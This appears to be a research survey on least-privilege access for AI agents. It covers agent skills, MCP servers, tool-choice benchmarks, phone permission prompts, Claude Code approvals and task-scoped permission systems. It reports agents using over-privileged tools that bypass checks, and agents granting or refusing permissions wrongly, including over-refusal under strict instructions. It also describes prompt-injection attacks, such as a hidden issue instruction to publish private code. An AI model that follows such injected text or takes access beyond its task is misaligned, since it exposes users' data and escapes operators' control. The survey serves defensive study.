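In 77% of the over-privileged skills, the excess came only from the written instructions, so a scanner that read just the scripts would have missed it.

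The researchers rewrote the skills so that an excessive action runs only if the user's request calls for it. In the labelled set, this cut over-privileged actions across the test requests from 472 to 54, and all the legitimate tasks they tested still worked. But many of the new conditions are instructions that the agent has to follow, and some of the remaining failures occurred because it overlooked one in a long file.

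The two skill studies drew on the same marketplaces. Pandey and colleagues found that 70% of skills had at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or reading files, and classed 5% as malicious or suspicious. Wu and colleagues' 10% refers to skills that exceed a request, which a skill can do without being malicious. The 70% is not a measure of overprivilege, because it includes every skill that needs to read a file.

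### Tool servers without a manifest

An MCP server gives the agent a list of its tools and what they do, but no standard list of the access its own code uses. Researchers can therefore count what the code uses but have no declaration to compare it with. A server installed on someone's computer typically runs with few restrictions.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 MCP applications for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 (56%), system functions such as starting another program in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%). They call these uses threats, but some are necessary, since a weather server, for example, has to use the network. The figures indicate how much damage a hijacked server might do, but they don't measure how many servers have access they don't need.

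Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular applications make more use of dangerous functions, because those with at most ten stars on GitHub account for 1,837 "calls". But the calls in that table add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications, so the table evidently counts applications. It shows only that most applications have few stars. The share that uses system functions actually rises with popularity:

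| GitHub stars | Applications | Share using system functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 45% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 68% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 91% |

Popular projects probably have more code and features, so their broader access doesn't make them more dangerous for what they do. But it is a reason not to treat popularity as a sign of limited access.

In *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at 200 servers chosen at random from 1,609 with more than 20 stars. They traced the functions each tool calls, used a language model to identify the sensitive ones, and reviewed the results by hand. The average server made 40.74 sensitive calls, but one AWS server made more than 2,000 of the 8,148 calls. Without it, the average would be at most 31.

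About 40% of the calls fetched public information from the internet, such as search results. Another 11% could run commands or change files on the user's computer, and 7% managed cloud services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each tool should ideally make one sensitive call, and they treat the average of 2.79 as a sign of excess. That standard is too strict, because a tool that moves a meeting has to read the calendar and then change it.

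They also recorded how the servers obtain access:

| Method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| API token | 95 | 47.5% |
| The user's approval of tool calls only | 85 | 42.5% |
| Password | 9 | 4.5% |
| OAuth | 6 | 3% |
| Other | 5 | 2.5% |

The researchers say that the 52% of servers using tokens or passwords fail to follow least privilege. This is fair for passwords, which usually give access to the whole account. But a token can be narrow, as GitHub's fine-grained tokens are, and a server's code doesn't show which kind its users create. Many users probably choose broad tokens because they are easier to set up, but the study didn't measure this. The study also describes a good alternative from AWS, which in some sensitive cases lets its MCP servers change only data they wrote themselves.

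### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Even with a suitable set of tools, an agent can use more access than a task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools. All six could complete the task, but three had more privilege than necessary. In one task, the agent must change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database and bypass the checks.

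The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, so it could retry the same tool or try another ordinary one. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but errors led it to switch to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Some developers similarly add permissions to prevent crashes.

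Real tools don't fail on every first call, so the published rates probably overstate how often agents do this in normal use. But the measure doesn't count agents that tried each ordinary tool once and then switched, even though a second attempt would have worked.

Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to follow least privilege helped only a little once tools began to fail. Training the models further to prefer less powerful tools worked much better and largely preserved their other abilities.

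A simpler remedy is to show the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models, with notes such as "administer, cost 8/10" added to the tool descriptions. At best, the notes halved the rate at which agents chose over-privileged tools, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. Notes about response times had no such effect, so the improvement came from the information about privilege, not the extra text.

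On most models, the notes mainly delayed the switch until the agent had tried every ordinary tool. Combining them with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks the agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That still leaves nearly half, so an operator who wants to prevent an agent from using a powerful tool has to withhold it. The notes must also come from someone the operator trusts, because a malicious tool server could label its most powerful tool as harmless.

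Neither group tested the strongest models of late 2026. Rates varied widely among the models they did test, so it would be unwise to assume a rate for a new one.

### Agents that answer permission prompts

Some agents operate a phone for its owner and must answer the permission prompts that appear. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests how well they do this. The researchers gave four models 67 tasks in five Android apps and inserted a prompt at the third step. They ran each task with four different prompts, one for access the task needed and three for access it didn't, making 1,072 trials in all. For example, while the agent set an alarm, the clock app might ask for the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. The task didn't need that access, so the right answer was to refuse or ask the user. Three experts reviewed the judgements about which access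 each task needed and disputed only one of the needed permissions.

The researchers also tried two additions to the agents' instructions. One told the agent to ask itself whether the task required the permission. The other set out a four-step check that ended in refusal unless the permission was strictly necessary. The first figure in each cell is the share of needed permissions the agent granted, and the second is the share of unneeded ones:

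| Model | Original instructions | Short reminder | Four-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 69% | 94% / 23% | 32% / 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% / 56% | 93% / 18% | 53% / 2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74% / 27% | 68% / 16% | 28% / under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 68% / 26% | 35% / 3% | 16% / 0% |

The reminder worked well for Gemini and Qwen, but it made GPT-5 refuse about two-thirds of the permissions it needed. The four-step check nearly eliminated unneeded grants by making the agents refuse most requests of any kind.

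The agents also relied too much on whether the request seemed to fit the app they were using. In one experiment, the calendar app asked for contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense. The four models granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task, but in 43 of 56 during a calendar task.

These results don't show whether agents are worse than people, because Bonné and colleagues recorded people's decisions on their own phones but didn't classify the requests as needed or unneeded.

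### What a 93% approval rate shows

Operators often rely on people to catch an agent's excess requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports a 93% approval rate for requests from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure in their proposal for elastic least privilege as a sign that people approve too readily.

The 93% approval rate is weak evidence for that. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code asks by default before every file change and shell command, so many prompts must concern steps that the user's request requires. A careful user would approve most of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and users refuse 70. Users who refuse at random would stop fewer than one of the harmful actions on average, while users who read every prompt might stop all 10 and refuse 60 others because they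 want the work done differently. The approval rate is 93% in both cases.

To tell these cases apart, someone would have to insert requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve. Anthropic says people stop paying close attention over time, which is plausible, but an approval rate can't prove it.

The 93% also excludes actions where users had turned prompts off. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that 62% of users had either bypassed prompts entirely or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. This is stronger evidence that constant prompts fail as a check, because users in those sessions see no request to refuse.

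In auto mode, Claude makes the permission decisions itself, and a separate classifier checks actions before they run. Anthropic says that its own research and several outside tests suggest this is safer than how a typical user handles permission prompts. Users can still write rules that allow certain commands without a check, but auto mode suspends very broad rules such as `python:*`. That wildcard lets the agent run any code it can write in Python, even though it names only one program.

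## Writing and checking the access declaration of an AI plan

Evidence from other software supports three predictions about access declarations in AI plans, which are too new to have a record like Android's. An operator can test each prediction.

### What the software record predicts

Planners will request too much access when a missing permission stops the task and an extra one carries no penalty. Some Android developers added permissions to prevent crashes for the same reason. An operator could test this by giving one planner the same tasks under two rules. Under the first, a missing permission ends the task. Under the second, the planner can request the permission later with little penalty, so it should request less access at the start.

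Tests of tool choice give this prediction some indirect support. When Parkinson and colleagues showed agents no privilege labels, Qwen3-8B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 8% of tasks if every tool worked, and in 70% if the first call to each ordinary tool failed. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 13% of tasks under both conditions, so the prediction may not hold for every model.

Planners will leave access out where nothing enforces the declaration, as developers of SmartThings apps and agent skills did. To measure the effect of enforcement, an operator can run the same tasks with a system that only logs undeclared access and again with one that blocks it. Blocking should reduce omissions, provided the planner knows the rule or learns from refusals. But excess requests should also rise, because an omission can now stop a task. An operator who counts only omissions or only excess requests will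 misjudge the effect of blocking.

When tools are coarse, any planner will have to request more access than a task needs. The unavoidable excess is whatever the smallest grant that covers the task includes beyond that need. A fair score for a planner leaves this excess out. If the platform splits a permission into narrower ones, the unavoidable excess should fall without any change to the planner.

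### How a plan differs from an app

A plan can request much less access than an app's manifest because it covers one task, while the manifest has to cover every feature that any user might open. But it is harder to specify what access an agent needs than what an app needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model represents all possible programs at once, and argues that existing work hasn't solved the problem of writing the policy.

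An agent can also rewrite its plan in seconds. An Android developer who forgot a permission had to publish an update, which was a reason to request permissions early. An agent can request access when the need arises, so it has less reason to hold access it doesn't yet need.

Different plans for the same task may need different access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a choice between a plan that reads sensitive local data and one that sends data to an outside service, and neither is better under every policy. Checking a declaration against one fixed plan would miss the alternative. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, because no general rule picks the best one. Ranking permissions by level isn't enough to choose between them, since Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant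 that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses a program can call) and one that reaches 355.

The most dangerous difference is that text the agent reads can mislead it. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, a technique called prompt injection. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 such attacks each. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time when agents chose each action as they went, and 79% when they wrote a plan first. These attacks were carefully crafted, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but writing a plan first is a weak defence on its own.

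### A procedure for declaring and checking access

An operator can check a plan's declaration in seven steps:

1. Name each operation and the resource it acts on, such as "read code in repository A".
2. For each step of the plan, list the access it needs, the reason, and the event that ends the need.
3. Derive a second estimate of the needed access without using the planner's list.
4. Compare the two lists in both directions.
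5. Issue short-lived credentials for the approved access, and enforce their limits outside the planner.
6. Log every use and every refusal.
7. Compare the log with the declaration after each step, and review the results across repeated tasks.

If a plan states when each need for access ends, the system can withdraw that access during the task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that changes a timeout setting in one file and then has to carry the change into another. Its system, PORTICO, lets the agent open the second file only for that part of the job, then withdraws the access. It also denies access to a plausible-looking file of notes that the task doesn't involve.

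The second estimate should come from sources an attacker can't easily change, such as the user's request, tool descriptions the operator has checked, and a permission map. If both estimates draw on the same malicious web page, they may contain the same bad entry, and comparing them won't reveal it. For a repeated task, logs of earlier runs can provide another estimate.

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in repository A. In this invented example, the two lists disagree about two permissions:

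| Access to repository A | Planner's list | Second estimate | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | yes | yes | Grant it for the diagnosis |
| Write code | yes | yes | Grant it once the agent has found the fault |
| Read build logs | no | yes | Ask how the agent will find the fault without them |
| Change settings | yes | no | Withhold it unless the planner gives a good reason |

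If both lists omit something the task needs, the operator will find out only when the system refuses it.

Enforcement has to be separate from the planner and cover every route the agent can take. Pirch and colleagues found that four agents that run on users' own computers all checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so an attacker who took over the input processing might also get past the check. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT asked for approval before some actions in its normal mode, but its agent mode could take the same kinds of action, such as opening Gmail, through a remote browser without asking.

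*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the log show, besides the credential, whose authority the agent used, for what task, and through which other agents the request passed. An auditor can then tell whether the agent used a permission for its declared purpose.

After each step, the operator can withdraw whatever the agent no longer needs. If the log shows undeclared access, the enforcement has a gap that the operator should fix before running more tasks. One run is too few to show that a permission is unneeded, so the operator should pool many runs of similar tasks before changing the standard grant.

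### The price of fixing a build

Elastic least privilege, the October 2026 proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, puts a price on access so that a planner can compare its options. The agent has a small permanent set of permissions and can borrow others within limits its owner has set. A separate program, the issuer, hands out the credentials and charges for each minute the agent holds extra access:

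```
cost per minute = stiffness × sum of (hardening × power)
stiffness       = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

Power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Hardening starts at 1, rises with repeated requests and falls back over time. Stiffness depends on φ, which measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the example, that combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. Stiffness is 1.5 when one of the three is present (φ = 1/3) and 3 when two are present (φ = 2/3). The issuer refuses any request that would complete the combination, however much budget the agent has.

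The agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can already read the repository's issues, which count as untrusted input because anyone can write them. Reading the code therefore uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository can also send data out, so stiffness rises to 3, and holding both permissions uses (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. If the agent asks for write access six minutes after asking to read, hardening raises this to about 14.

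| Time | Access held | Units per minute | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 minutes, finding the fault | Read | 1.5 | 9 |
| Next 6 minutes, fixing it | Read and write | 14 | 84 |
| **Total** | | | **93** |

If the agent instead asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, its total would be 20 × 12, or 240 units. Most of the difference comes from releasing access early. An agent that asked for both at once but released them after 12 minutes would have a total of 144. One that read first but then held write access for 20 minutes would have a total of about 290, more than if it had asked for everything at the start.

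The 20 minutes is the longest lease, or period of borrowed access, the issuer allows for writing. A read lease can last 60 minutes. The agent also has a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all the extra access. Without the owner's approval, even a hijacked agent can use at most 900 units in an hour, which is the full budget plus 300 units of refill.

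Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which an instruction hidden in a public issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories, one a minute, before the price stops it. The issuer then combines the next 22 requests into one question for the owner. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to the repositories, after having access to each for 11 to 18 minutes.

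That is enough time to copy the code into the agent's memory, so the budget alone wouldn't have protected it. The ban on combining these permissions stops the leak, because opening a pull request would add a way to send data out. *AgentCap* (2026) also forbids dangerous pairs of permissions, but only when an agent would hold both at the same time. In the elastic proposal, the session still counts as having seen sensitive data after the agent gives up access to it, so a second attempt to publish also fails.

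This rule also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception. It depends on correct labels, too, because the issuer won't recognise the forbidden combination if someone fails to label a tool as able to send data out.

The 93 and 240 illustrate how the pricing works but don't measure how much a planner would save. They come from a short simulation using prices the researchers chose, not from an experiment with real agents. The researchers' later test of visible privilege labels suggests that many planners would respond only partly to prices.

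### Results for task-scoped permissions

Systems that limit permissions to what a task needs have mostly been tested in simulations. The tests measure different things, and few report how many tasks were completed along with how often the system refused needed access and how much unneeded access it left in place.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent works. A policy can limit a tool's arguments as well as the tool itself, for instance by allowing messages to only one person. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed rules, checks each revision. Revisions that only remove access take effect automatically, and those that add access need approval.

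In one example, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a certain email. The policy initially allows only a search for that email. The instructions are to summarise the user's recent emails and send the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to expand. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posting only to that name. No planner could have declared all of this access from the request alone. If another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the policy would have to expand again, and an approver can refuse.

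On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. The test assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. A rival defence that removed whole tools, regardless of their arguments, reduced task completion more and stopped fewer attacks. Only 6% of policy revisions needed approval, though this doesn't show how many prompts a user would see per task.

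These results are better evidence about attacks than about excess access. Shi and colleagues allowed all the common read-only tools they considered harmless, and an attack test doesn't measure how much unneeded reading this permitted. The main tests also used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. *Ajar* (2026) is a better example for future tests to follow, because it measures both whether a defence allows enough access and how much unneeded access it leaves open.

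Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both kinds of error in the September 2026 evaluation. The dataset has 600 invented office tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw six examples:

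| Result | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks refused a needed permission | 21% | 11% |

The 21% comes from only 100 test tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Noyan had set a standard for real use in advance, and no version met it. The standard included refusing needed access in fewer than 10% of tasks. The test compared lists of permissions without running an agent, so it doesn't show how many tasks would have failed.

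Noyan also reports that limits based on an employee's role removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access, and that adding the small model raised this to 84.4%. This measure counts removing needed access as a gain, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined system refused needed access in 23% of tasks. But by Noyan's weights, only about a tenth of the access it granted was excess, so most of the reduction came from removing access that wasn't needed.

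Noyan blames the remaining errors on coarse permissions, especially one for reading databases, which accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess. The test can't establish this, because it counted database access as excess only when the model included that permission and the task's label didn't, which is the model's mistake. If a task needed one table and got the whole database, the test counted no excess. Coarse permissions may therefore cause more excess than Noyan measured, but they don't explain the excess in the results.

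Coding agents also make both kinds of error. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests whether models can identify which files each of 120 terminal tasks must read, write or run. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which summarises research on this problem, leading models left out permissions the work needed and granted unused or sensitive ones. Making a model generally more cautious therefore won't fix its declarations, because it could refuse more of what the task needs and still grant the wrong files.

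### When a tight declaration stops the task

Noyan's results support the objection that tight declarations will make agents useless. If an operator ran 1,000 tasks a day and 21% lacked a permission, someone would have to handle 210 requests or failures a day. Rules against combinations can also do damage if they apply to what an agent might do instead of what it does. When Noyan applied such rules to everything a role allowed, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. Only one of the 57 needed both halves of the forbidden pair.

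Progent's results are more encouraging, probably because a refused agent could get more access during the task. How quickly the agent can correct its declaration therefore matters more than how tight the first one is. An operator can let the agent add low-risk, reversible access automatically and log it, while requiring approval to delete data, send it outside the company or change permissions.

Some refusals result from vague requests. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives permissions from the wording of the task. If a user writes "read this file and follow the instructions", the system can't determine which payments or messages the user wants, so it asks. The paper's 100 test tasks include vague requests and rewritten versions that state the details. The system should block calls that a vague request doesn't specify and allow the same calls when the rewritten version specifies them. For routine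 work, a template with fields for the recipient and the amount could prevent many interruptions.

A refusal can also be the right outcome. In Parkinson and colleagues' test of tool choice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 20% of tasks, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. These stops were scored as failures, although stopping was safer than switching to a more powerful tool. When the researchers told the model to follow least privilege and retry failed tools, it completed 32%, so caution and usefulness don't always conflict.

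Handing approvals to another model reduces the burden but adds new errors. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals and found none that fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

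Before imposing tight limits, an operator can estimate how much they would disrupt an agent's work by running the checks in log-only mode, which records what the system would have refused. The operator should then run the same tasks with the limits enforced, since agents may find another way when the system refuses a request. *Permission Denied* (2026) compares coding agents on 89 terminal tasks under three levels of restriction and includes a check that the tasks remain solvable. Without such a check, the operator could blame the agent for failing a task that the policy had made impossible.
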